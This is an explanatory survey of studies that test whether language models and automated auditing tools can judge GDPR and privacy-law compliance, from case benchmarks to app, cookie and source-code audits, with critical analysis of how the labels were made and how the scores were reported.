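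A lawyer would start by asking whether the practice involves personal data and whether the GDPR applies to the organisation. If so, the lawyer looks for a legal basis, checks the principles and specific duties, and applies any special rules, such as those for health data. A practice that breaks any of these requirements is unlawful, so one sentence can prove a breach, for instance that a clinic posted its patients' diagnoses online by mistake. To conclude that a practice is lawful, the lawyer has to check every rule that applies, and a short account rarely contains enough facts for that.

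### Describing a practice as a flow of information

Several research teams first convert the account into a fixed scheme taken from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, privacy means that information moves only in ways that suit the setting, as when a patient tells a doctor about an illness, not that it stays secret. Five parameters describe each movement, and the table applies them to two of Trolley's practices.

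| Parameter | Delivering an order | Selling location data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Trolley | Trolley |
| Recipient | Courier firm | Advertising broker |
| Subject | Customer | Customer |
| Type of information | Address | Movements |
| Condition of transfer | Only to deliver the order | Customer agreed only to delivery estimates |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that computer scientists use the five parameters but leave out the rest of the theory. In Nissenbaum's account, the parameters only describe a flow of information, which the analyst must then compare with the accepted norms of that setting. If a new practice breaks a norm, the analyst asks who gains and who loses, which values it affects, and whether it serves the setting's purpose. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies of language models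 and found that several treated any breach of a statute as a breach of privacy. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

A compliance checker has the opposite problem, because a flow can fit everyone's expectations and still be unlawful. Customers expect a courier to receive their address, but Trolley breaks Article 28 if it has no processing contract with the courier. The five parameters have no obvious place for that contract. They summarise well who sends what to whom, but compliance with the GDPR also depends on duties that the flow doesn't show.

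### Where the cases come from

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the scheme to build *PrivaCI-Bench*, a collection of cases that several later studies also use. They reduced the condition of transfer to purpose and consent, which leaves out storage periods, security and whether a company could manage with less data. The GDPR part has 3,137 cases, 2,462 labelled "prohibited" and 675 "permitted". None is labelled "not applicable", so the collection cannot test whether a model recognises situations outside the GDPR.

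The researchers copied the prohibited cases from online databases and enforcement trackers. Trackers list fines and other penalties, as *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) explains, so they contain few practices that an authority examined and accepted. The records also varied in quality in 2020, when authorities in Hungary and Spain published detailed decisions while some in Germany issued short press releases. According to *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020), the EU had no common database of national decisions, and researchers relied on collections kept by law firms and campaign groups.

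Li and colleagues took their permitted cases from privacy policies and added synthetic vignettes. They reasoned that large technology companies write their policies carefully to meet legal standards. But some of the policies come from the OPP-115 corpus, which predates the GDPR, and a policy can openly describe an unlawful practice, as Trolley's does with contact lists.

Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 GDPR cases and agreed with about 97% of the labels. This shows that the software recorded outcomes accurately, but it does not establish that practices labeled "permitted" were lawful, because no authority had ruled on them.

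### Scores of about 92%

Li and colleagues gave six models the account and the three options. They repeated the test with an instruction to plan and reason step by step, and for three small models they also added legal text found by a search program. The table shows accuracy on the GDPR cases.

| Model | Account only | Reasoning in steps | With retrieved law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.0% | 65.7% | – |
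| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 47.9% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.0% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 90.1% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 68.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-4o mini's fall to 65.7% is probably weak evidence about its legal reasoning. The researchers limited the length of replies and marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it. The gap between 65.7% and the model's F1 score of 78% suggests that about three in ten replies were unreadable or chose "not related", which is always wrong here, and that about 95% of the rest were right. DeepSeek-R1's two figures are close, so its fall must have another cause.

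Retrieval made all three small models worse. When Li and colleagues supplied the applicable articles directly, accuracy rose, so retrieval had probably found the wrong passages. But part of that gain may have come from a hint, since the article an authority applied reveals what the case was about.

Training on such cases also raises the score. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, split the collection, which also covers the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, into 80% for training and 20% for testing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote worked solutions to the training cases, and a small model, OpenThinker-7B, learned from those that passed a check. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward:

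reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0

OpenThinker-7B's accuracy on the GDPR test cases rose from 87.3% to 91.7% after training on the worked solutions, and to 92.2% after reinforcement learning. The paper's headline gain of 17.64 percentage points is averaged over the three laws and measured against a weaker model. Most of it comes from the AI Act, and the gain over that weaker model on the GDPR is 4.1 points.

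*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same 628 GDPR cases, without training on the collection, and found that both also judge 92.2% (579) correctly. Always answering "prohibited" would score 76%, because that is the correct verdict in 478 of the cases. The best systems make 49 errors, about a third of the 150 that this baseline makes. With 628 cases, chance alone can move a score by about two points in either direction, so the order of the leading systems means little.

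### Clues in the wording

The accounts of permitted and prohibited practices come from different kinds of source, so a model may score well by recognising the source. The accounts of permitted practices are slightly longer, averaging 66 words against 56, but differences in wording may matter more.

*ContextLens* prints one account of a prohibited practice and one of a permitted practice. In the first, a doctor's website lacks a privacy policy, "which is necessary to inform users" about their data. In the second, Microsoft changes its privacy policy, and the account adds that the changes "did not reduce user rights but clarified existing practices". Each account contains part of the legal conclusion. Two accounts are not enough to show that the other 626 do the same, but a summary of an enforcement decision will often repeat the authority's reasons, and a text based on a company's own policy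 will often repeat the company's assurances.

Researchers could test whether a model relies on the style of an account rather than the law by deleting the evaluative phrases, or by changing one decisive fact in a real case and checking whether the verdict changes. Neither *PrivaCI-Bench* nor *ContextLens* reports such a test. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines the same problem in predictions of UK Employment Tribunal outcomes. Reinforcement learning could increase this reliance, because Hu and colleagues give the same reward whether a model reaches the label through the law or through the style of the account.

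### Naming the broken rule

A model that reaches its verdicts by applying the law should also be able to name the article that a company broke. Kim and colleagues tested this on GDPR cases from PrivaCI-Bench and on 406 decisions by South Korea's data protection commission, counting an answer as correct if the authority had found that article violated. The model they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, gets 88% or 89% of the GDPR verdicts right when it only has to choose among three options. The precision figures below are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

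| Method | GDPR: precision | Recall | F1 | Korea: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 31% | 73% | 44% | 18% | 88% | 29% |
| Five parameters of contextual integrity | 60% | 56% | 58% | 37% | 28% | 32% |
| Rules as program code | 52% | 75% | 61% | 42% | 80% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model named about two wrong articles for every right one under the GDPR, and more than four under Korean law. These ratios somewhat overstate its errors, because authorities do not always cite every article that a practice breaks. Still, a company that wants to fix a practice needs to know which rule the practice breaks, and a high score on the three-way choice does not show that a model can identify that rule.

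The five parameters worked fairly well on the GDPR cases but poorly on the Korean ones, where they missed 72% of the violations. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the Korean law, which has more conditions and cross-references. In their own method, GPT-5 turns each article into code that tests whether the article applies and whether the organisation complied. The small model then answers only the narrow factual questions in that code.

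This separation guards against misleading accounts because the code checks every article, whatever the account emphasises. In one Korean case, the account was about a data breach, and GPT-5 on its own focused on security and missed that the organisation had no legal ground to hold resident registration numbers.

GPT-5 condensed each Korean decision into a short description, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the originals. They acknowledge that summaries of decided cases leave out distracting or buried facts and underrepresent borderline situations.

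### Ranking the rules

ContextLens also breaks the GDPR into smaller questions. The model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision, and a program combines the answers using a fixed order of precedence:

scope > special conditions > specific provisions > general principles

The scope group covers Articles 2 and 3, which set out when and where the GDPR applies. Special conditions include the rules on children's consent, sensitive data, transfers abroad and employment. Specific provisions cover legal bases, some obligations and people's rights, and the general principles come from Article 5. If the groups disagree, the higher-ranked one prevails. If the program finds no ground for permitting the practice, it returns "prohibited".

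The table compares asking a single direct question with using the ContextLens procedure. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are reasoning models, so they produce a long chain of thought before answering even the direct question.

| Model | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 88.9% | 58.7% | 86.6% |
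| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.4% | 85.2% | 46.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 91.9% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 89.3% | 75.3% | 87.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.7% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4% | 80.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% |

Averaged over both laws, the procedure helped the smaller models. On the GDPR alone, only Llama improved, by about 12 cases, and every reasoning model got worse. The large gains are all on the AI Act, and much of them comes from how researchers built that test. For PrivaCI-Bench, GPT-4o wrote AI Act cases from chains of answers to an online compliance questionnaire, and the questionnaire's result became the label. ContextLens asks the model the same questions, so the model retraces the steps that produced the label, an advantage it doesn't have on the GDPR cases.

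Rules also help a small model by supplying knowledge it lacks. On a task about US telemarketing rules, Qwen 2.5 7B got 45% right on its own and 92% with code that GPT-5 wrote for Kim and colleagues. GPT-5 alone got 91%. A strong model already has most of this knowledge, so a fixed procedure can add little and may reduce its accuracy.

On the GDPR, the ContextLens procedure lowers accuracy partly because of how it handles doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "not sure" to more than seven provisions per case, compared with about five for GPT-4o mini and Llama, and the program treats an unconfirmed basis as absent. But this explains only a small part of the loss. When Li and colleagues excluded the 31 cases in which Gemini's answers gave no ground for either verdict, its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.1%, still well below its direct score.

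The order of precedence probably matters more. It suits rules that conflict, where a specific exception should override a general rule, but most GDPR duties have to be met together. For the doctor's website, DeepSeek-R1 accepted a contract with patients as a possible legal basis for handling their data, and the final verdict was "permitted". But the missing privacy policy breaches Article 13 whatever the legal basis. The paper lists legal bases among the specific provisions but elsewhere places them in the scope group at the top. If the program uses the second placement, one valid legal basis outranks the missing policy.

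ContextLens also treats the rules on sensitive data in Article 9 as overriding Article 6. Li and colleagues mention that some scholars would apply both. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that processing health data requires both an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6.

The group on obligations contains only Articles 40 and 42, which cover voluntary codes of conduct and certification. It omits many duties, including those on processing contracts, security, breach notification and impact assessments. The program can catch a security failure only through the general principle in Article 5, which ranks lowest.

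Models may also score lower under ContextLens because it weakens hints in the wording of the account. A direct question lets a model respond to the whole account, including any such hints, while ContextLens asks about one provision at a time. If the direct scores partly reflect hints, then part of the drop makes the scores more accurate. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

### Facts that the accounts leave out

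Li and colleagues used the "not sure" answers to count missing facts. For the GDPR, they tracked 32 factors, each tied to a provision that could affect the verdict.

| Model | Cases with at least one unknown factor | Average number of unknown factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 7.5 |

In one example, a person accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions, and most models consider this consent valid. But the example does not give the person's age, and in the EU a child under 13 cannot give valid consent without a parent's authorisation.

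These figures reflect the summaries more than the cases. An authority that investigated a company usually had hundreds of pages of facts, which somebody reduced to about 56 words. Also, not every unknown factor would change the verdict. If a shop published its customers' passwords, it broke the law whether or not it also transfers data abroad. Missing facts matter most when the verdict is "permitted", because any of them might reveal a breach.

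The evidence that missing facts cause wrong verdicts is mixed. For GPT-4o mini, unknown factors about the legal basis appeared in 69% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the right ones. Gemini's figures were 63% and 58%, and Llama's two figures were almost equal. Two graduate students with legal training agreed completely with the models' lists of missing factors in a sample, but they were judging whether the gaps were plausible. The three models agreed little with one another about which factors were missing (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.21). A model can list plausible gaps, but this does not show that it can identify the one the case depends on.

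A lawyer would ask the client for the decisive fact. *LexPilot* (2026) tested that skill on consultations about Chinese civil cases. The models were told to ask a clarifying question and had two attempts. They passed if they asked one question that was relevant and answerable from the file. The best model, Claude Opus 5, still failed in 26% of consultations.

Without such an instruction, models often supply the missing facts themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models assumed the missing details without saying so and answered 41% of the time. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), standard models ruled on a person's eligibility even when the researchers withheld a fact that the legal test required.

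### Microsoft's policy update

The Microsoft account shows what happens when facts are missing and the model must choose. Microsoft changed its privacy policy and told all users by email and on its website, and the changes clarified existing practices. The label is "permitted". Using ContextLens, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether any legal basis applied:

- Consent: no, because telling users about a change is not the same as asking them to agree.
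- Contract: not sure, because the account does not show what the contract contains or whether the processing is necessary for it.
- Legal obligation: no, because the account mentions none.

It could not confirm any other basis either, so the program returned "prohibited", which counted as an error.

The label can reasonably be defended, since nothing in the account breaks a rule and a transparent company should tell people about changes. Gemini's verdict is also defensible, because Article 5 requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance and the account gives no legal basis. Li and colleagues inspected the case and concluded that "prohibited" might be correct.

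The account mainly describes a document. It does not mention which data Microsoft uses or for what purpose, so nobody can decide from it whether the use is necessary for a contract. A careful lawyer would answer that the account gives too little information for either verdict, but the test does not offer that option.

When an account omits a relevant fact, two programs that read it identically can reach opposite verdicts, depending on how their designers chose to handle the omission. ContextLens returns "prohibited" because Li and colleagues consider a wrongly permitted violation more harmful than a false alarm, and they recommend that a person review such cases. Kim and colleagues' program finds a violation only if the record proves it, as in a court where the accuser bears the burden of proof.

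### Questions from complete decisions

Tests on short summaries cannot show how well a model handles a full case file. *MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 penalty decisions by the UK's data protection authority, which average 60 pages. DeepSeek-V3.1 turned the authority's findings into 950 questions, 647 yes-or-no and 303 with four options. Three people with legal training checked 30 questions and found 92% faithful to the original.

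The tested models read selected passages, not whole decisions. A search program picked one, three or five passages from the facts, the legal framework, and notes that another model had written on how the two fit together. These scores are the best across all settings.

| Model | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64% |
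| Random guessing | 42% |

The 42% figure is based on the assumption that "yes" and "no" are equally common. All 15 decisions end in a penalty, so one answer may well be much more common than the other, and a program that always gave it would then beat random guessing by a wide margin. The scores also depend on how many passages the search returns. When GPT-4o mini received only facts, its accuracy rose from 65% with one passage to 78% with five.

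The largest model came last, partly because it sometimes declined to answer when the passages were insufficient. In the runs that used keyword search, it declined 8% to 22% of the questions, and each refusal counted as an error. Its accuracy in those runs was between 24% and 57%, so refusals explain only some of its errors. This scoring penalises a model for declining to answer, though a lawyer given one passage from a 60-page file might do the same.

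Jing and colleagues' questions, like those in the professional exams, state the issue in advance. Someone reviewing the file on Birthlink, which had destroyed irreplaceable records, would have to think of security, accountability and breach notification unprompted.

### Weighing interests

None of these GDPR studies reports a separate score for legitimate interests, the legal basis that requires the most judgment. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) applies the three requirements of this basis to real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which advertisers compete to show an advertisement to a particular visitor. The company's interest may be legitimate, since a recital of the GDPR mentions direct marketing. Necessity is harder to establish, because the company could advertise without collecting so much data. Even if the processing is necessary, somebody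 must still weigh the company's income against the visitors' rights. A model can easily write out both sides, but the verdict depends on how much weight each side gets.

The nearest evidence concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but often weighs a person's rights against other interests. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how strongly 45 yes-or-no features of a case, such as delay or access to a lawyer, influenced the Court and ten language models. It used 1,000 of the Court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. Each model received a score, where 1 means that it weighs the features in the same proportions as the Court and 0 means no relation.

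| Model | Similarity to the Court's weighting |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.21 |

The other three models fell in between. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted the result, so a buyer cannot use them to tell whether a model weighs interests as a court would. However, the features capture only part of what influenced the judges. A statistical model that used these features to predict the Court's decisions ranked a violation above a non-violation 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

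Prompts may not close such a gap. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT decided cases as law students did, following the formal rules more closely than professional judges. Attempts to make it decide like the judges failed. The researchers question whether the judges should be the standard at all, since they may have departed from the rules to avoid an unjust result. But the legitimate interests test itself requires weighing competing interests, so a model that only follows formal rules would leave part of the test undone.

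Researchers have material for a proper test of whether models can judge compliance. *Privacy Newsletter May 2026* describes a digest of cases on legitimate interests with examples of both compliant and non-compliant conduct. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) pairs 500 sets of facts with the holdings of European authorities and courts, taken from the database GDPRhub, to test whether search programs can find relevant decisions. The same pairs could test judgment if the holdings were hidden from the model. A test could also grade the reasoning behind each verdict, as law students did for GPT-5.4 on 30 recent Strasbourg cases in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026).

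### When the experts disagree

Users most need help with contested cases, and there is some evidence that models do worst on them. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested whether models could spot passages in French court decisions that apply a legal rule without citing it. Experts disagreed on 33% of the items, and those items accounted for 10 of the 12 false alarms among the system's 50 highest-ranked passages and 29 of the 49 among its top 200.

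A model's verdict on a contested question can also change when the question is reworded. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which GPT-4.1 answered 2,000 rephrasings of each of five disputed legal questions. The verdict changed in at most 3% of rephrasings for two of the questions, 2% to 9% for another, and 28% to 52% for the other two. The questions came from hard-fought appeals, so verdicts in ordinary cases should be more stable.

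None of the GDPR tests above scores a model separately on cases where authorities or courts reached different results. Each case has only one label, so the labels don't show such disagreement. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) points out that the recorded outcome of a case can depend on appeals, settlements and procedural decisions. For example, Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) reports, without naming the company, that a court upheld the fine on 18 March 2025. A year later a Luxembourg court annulled it.

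Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which ContextLens cites in its opening example about children, was also annulled. The Court of Rome issued the ruling on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports that the grounds were procedural, because the Irish authority had become responsible for OpenAI and the Italian one no longer had jurisdiction. No court has decided whether OpenAI's practices were lawful. A benchmark that still labels them "prohibited" relies on an annulled decision, but the annulment doesn't support the label "permitted" either.

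## Comparing documents with what systems do

The tests of lawfulness treated each description of a practice as accurate. In real cases the description usually comes from the organisation under review, often as a privacy policy, so even a model that interprets the policy perfectly can assess only what the organisation chose to write.

### Identical policies, different conduct

Suppose Trolley and 999 other grocery apps publish the same promise to share location data with nobody, but Trolley and 299 of the others sell it. A checker that is given only the text gets identical input for every app, so it can't tell the 300 false promises from the 700 true ones. If it accepts the promise, it misses all 300 violations, and if it rejects the promise, it wrongly flags 700 honest firms. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't show which firms sell the data.

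Comparing a company's privacy policy with another document from the same company helps only a little. *PrivPRISM* (2026) looks for discrepancies between developers' privacy policies and the data safety declarations they submit to Google Play. A discrepancy means that at least one of the two is wrong or incomplete, but a developer who makes the same false statement in both passes the check.

Evidence of conduct has to come from somewhere else, and each kind has its own gaps.

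| Evidence | What it could reveal about Trolley | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | The app reads the location and hands it to a broker's software | Whether anybody runs that code, and what Trolley's servers do |
| Network traffic | The phone sends coordinates to the broker | The purpose, and any sale from Trolley's own servers |
| Consent banner or form | Customers have no way to refuse | Whether a refusal changes anything |
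| Logs | Which data the app recorded, and when | Events that nobody logged |
| Transcript of an AI agent | What the agent told a customer or did with the customer's record | Everything outside the conversation |

If Trolley collects the coordinates itself and sells them from its own database, its code and traffic look just like those of a grocer that doesn't sell them. Detecting the sale would then require the contract or the server records, which an authority can demand under Article 58 but a researcher cannot.

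### Matching data flows to statements

To compare an app with its policy, researchers run the app on a phone and record each transmission as a pair, consisting of a type of data and its recipient. They reduce the policy's sentences to the same form and look for matches. Andow and colleagues did this in 2020 with PoliCheck, which built on PolicyLint, their tool for finding contradictions in privacy policies. *A CI-based Auditing Framework for Data Collection Practices* (2023) describes how PoliCheck sorts the pairs into four categories. A disclosure is clear if a statement names exactly that data and that recipient, vague if it covers them only in broader terms, omitted if no statement matches, and ambiguous if statements conflict. A later tool, PurPliance, also compares the purpose of the transmission.

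PoliCheck counts a vague disclosure as consistent. If Trolley's policy had mentioned "sharing information with partners", the transmission to the broker would have matched the policy, although few readers would guess from those words that Trolley sells records of their movements. The comparison tests whether a policy is true, but not whether its disclosures are adequate.

Andow and colleagues ran PoliCheck on 13,796 Android apps. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* (Chen, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 42.4% of those apps misrepresented or omitted some data flows. Like the other early tools, PoliCheck missed unusual sentences, and each time it did, a disclosed flow looked like an omission.

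Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, used a language model to list the types of data collected, as disclosed in each privacy policy. On two sets of expert-labelled policies, machine-translated into all 24 official EU languages, its F1 scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. The researchers then compared the policies of 2,611 apps in the Spanish Google Play store with the apps' privacy labels and recorded traffic. The discrepancies were most pronounced among public-sector apps. An audit limited to English would have skipped many of these, because their policies were mostly in Spanish, while those of popular commercial apps were mostly in English.

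The discrepancies often involved technical data about the device, which the app passed on through ready-made components from other companies. Developers may not know everything these components transmit. An omission can still breach Article 13, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied.

Chen and colleagues looked at logs instead of traffic. One tester used each of 1,000 Android apps for 15 minutes on a Google Pixel 5 while a computer recorded the phone's log, which produced almost 87 million lines. The researchers searched these for sensitive information, using a keyword list that a language model had helped extend, and compared the results with each policy's statements about logging. They found sensitive information in the logs of 67.6% of the apps, and only four apps (0.4%) were fully consistent with their policies.

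The paper's abstract gives 67.6% as the share of apps that leaked information their policies did not mention, but its introduction gives it as the share that leaked anything, and says that 76.92% of those leaked something unmentioned. On the second reading, about 52% of apps had unmentioned leaks. Only four apps were consistent, largely because just 28.5% had policies that mentioned logging. But if an app logs email addresses and its policy says it collects them, users have been told the main thing, even if the policy never mentions logging. An entry in the phone's log also shows only that the app handled the data, and only network traffic would show that the app sent the data to anyone.

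### Cookies after an opt-out

Websites are easier to observe than apps because any visitor's browser can record a site's cookies, small files that the site stores in the browser and often uses to recognise visitors. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) compared 998 websites' cookies with their privacy policies under California's privacy law. That law lets companies track people until they opt out, whereas EU law generally requires consent first. Californians can opt out through Global Privacy Control, a signal that the browser sends to every site and that companies covered by the law must honour.

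GPT-4o read the policies, and its answers matched the researchers' labels 97% of the time on 100 of them. A program then visited each site's homepage from California in mid-2025 with six browser settings, including a plain browser, one that sent the opt-out signal and one with an ad blocker. On sites the law covers, the signal cut advertising cookies by 55% and the blocker cut them by 83%.

Dawoud and colleagues report that 39% of sites whose policies claim to honour the signal showed no reduction in advertising cookies when the browser sent it. They found 163 policies that make this claim and had cookie data for 151 of the sites. The 39% represents 43 of the 110 sites in this group that set advertising cookies both with and without the signal. This excludes sites where the signal removed all the advertising cookies and sites that never set any. Measured against all 151, the share is 28%.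 That is still a lot of sites, and a regulator would want to look at each of the 43.

Even the record of cookies depends on the researchers' choices. A cookie's label names the site it belongs to, and by that label only 4.3% of the 19,119 cookies came from third parties. But many outside companies run scripts on the page that set cookies in the site's own name. When Dawoud and colleagues traced each cookie to the script that created it, the share was 40.4%. They also crawled each site only once per setting. The number of cookies varies from visit to visit, so chance explains some of the differences between settings.

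An error in reading the policy or in measuring the site can produce a false mismatch between them. Of 269 covered sites that set third-party advertising cookies, 26 had policies in which GPT-4o found no mention of collecting data. If GPT-4o misses such a statement in 3% of policies, about 8 of those 26 mismatches would be its errors. Errors like these matter most when a mismatch is rare, so a person should reread the policy before treating a rare mismatch as a finding.

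Some apparent mismatches between a site's policy and its behavior are not mismatches under the law. Of 187 covered sites that set cookies and whose policies deny selling data, 95 set third-party advertising cookies. A cookie can start what Californian law counts as a sale, but it isn't one by itself. Dawoud and colleagues therefore treat all their results as leads for manual review, not as proven violations.

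### Banners and consent forms

A policy that relies on consent is accurate only if people had a real choice. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Authorities have concluded that a cookie banner with an "accept" button needs an equally accessible way to refuse.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, checked this one requirement on archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. The share of compliant sites rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024 and was higher in countries whose authorities had issued more guidance and taken more action. Toubiana works at the CNIL, France's supervisory authority.

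Their detector finds banners with the help of a language model and classifies the buttons with a separate machine-learning model. When it reports a missing reject button, it is right 91.5% of the time, but it catches only 65.2% of the banners without one. Suppose it flags 400 banners out of 1,000. Then about 366 flags are right, and the real number of banners without a reject button is:

366 / 0.652 ≈ 561

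Errors that stay constant over time would not change the trend, as in the Swiss comparison of policies before and after a change in the law. An authority could write to the firms behind the 400 flagged sites, since few of them would be wrongly flagged, but it could not assume that the other 600 sites comply.

A reject button also reveals little about what happens after a click. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) summarises studies in which many sites kept collecting data after people refused. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes how, once somebody accepts tracking cookies on one site, the browser sends those cookies to the tracking company from other sites before the person has answered the banners there. An auditor who visits each site with a fresh browser will not see this.

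Ordinary web forms collect names, email addresses and birth dates, and often ask for consent too. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents Cosmic, a checker that examines a privacy policy together with the forms it describes. A language model finds the purposes for which the policy relies on consent. An agent, a model that can take actions such as clicking through pages, then looks for the matching forms. The program converts each form into a fixed format and applies logical rules that the researchers worked out with privacy experts. The model gathers the facts and ordinary software determines compliance, a division of labour that also helped a small model in Kim and colleagues' test on GDPR cases.

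One of the paper's examples is a waiting list form on the website of the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, with a checkbox for people who do *not* want promotional emails. Anyone who leaves it empty is treated as having agreed to receive them. An empty box is not consent under the GDPR, although a policy that mentions "marketing with your consent" would appear to match this form.

Cosmic examined 3,598 consent forms on 5,823 websites and reported violations on 94.1% of them. Its reported true positive rate (recall) for violations is 99.1%. Recall is less informative when violations are this common, because a program that flagged every form would reach 100% and, if Cosmic's results are right, would be wrong about only 6% of forms. A company with a well-designed form needs to know how often Cosmic wrongly flags such forms.

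### Breaches in source code

In *GDPR-Bench-Android*, Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested whether automated methods can find GDPR breaches in source code, which would help developers catch them before publishing an app. They surveyed more than fifty open-source projects, found with search terms such as "keylogger" and "spy", and kept fifteen. They deliberately included spyware and remote-control tools because these contain many clear breaches. Keyword searches narrowed the projects' histories to 64 sets of code changes. Three graduate researchers then marked the offending code and named the GDPR article it broke. A second reviewer checked each record independently, and a senior expert with a technical and legal background validated the labels.

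The result is 1,951 records covering 23 articles. Each record pairs a code snippet with one article, and many snippets appear in several records, so there are only 887 different snippets. One remote-control tool, AhMyth, supplies 1,044 of the records.

The labels are debatable even in the paper's own example, a single line that opens the phone's camera. One record lists the line under Article 6 because the code does not verify a legal basis. Another lists it under Article 32, on security, because the code does not document the processing, although the duty to document processing is in Article 30. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the app might request consent in a part they did not analyse. Code in a public repository also processes nobody's data until someone runs it, and whether a legal basis exists depends on that person's situation. The collection is good evidence of risky code but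 weaker evidence of 1,951 actual breaches.

Ran and colleagues compared four approaches:

- Eight plain models received the code with a short description of the articles, and replied with article numbers.
- A retrieval method gave GPT-4o the most similar passages from the GDPR and from a collection of labelled code.
- An agent, also based on GPT-4o, could look up articles, search the code for sensitive operations and run a simple rule check, as often as it needed.
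- A program without any language model parsed the code and applied more than 35 fixed rules, such as "collects a device identifier and has no consent check, therefore Article 6".

In the first test, each method named the articles that a whole file, a module or a few lines had broken, and was marked correct if its first answer was among the labels. In the second, it had to list every article a snippet had broken. The researchers scored these lists with the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each article, so an article with one example counts as much as one with 400. The table shows the three special methods and four of the eight plain models.

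| Method | Whole file | A few lines | Full list (macro-F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.7% | 61.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 57.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 27.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 7.3% | 56.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 17.4% | 50.8% | 1.6% |
| Fixed code rules | 9.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

No approach did best in every test, which Ran and colleagues explain by how much code each one can use. The agent did best on whole files because it can search a long file for references to the camera or contact list and focus on those lines. When given only a few lines, a plain model can recognise the suspicious operation without searching. The fixed rules need context, since a rule about a missing consent check only works if the code where the check should be is included. Retrieval had the highest precision on full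 lists, but it was only 7.1%.

These explanations are plausible, but some of the scores are inconsistent. If Qwen's first answer was right for 61.6% of the 887 snippets, it correctly identified at least 546 violations. The most frequent article, Article 6, has only 442 records, so the 546 must cover at least two articles. Qwen's average recall over all 23 articles would then have to exceed 5%, but the paper reports 0.9%. The line test must therefore have used different snippets or counted something else as right, so its high scores are poor evidence that a model can name the rule that a line of code breaks.

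The file scores are surprisingly low by contrast. They are much lower than the line scores, even though a file's labels include the labels of every line in it, which gives a guess more chances of being right. Articles 5, 6, 25 and 32 make up 73% of all records, so a program that listed those four for every file would probably get at least one right in most files. The best method got at least one right in its first five answers for 40% of files.

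On the full list, a program that answered "Article 6" for every snippet would reach a macro-F1 of about 2.9%, if each of the 442 records belongs to a different snippet. Six of the eleven methods scored lower.

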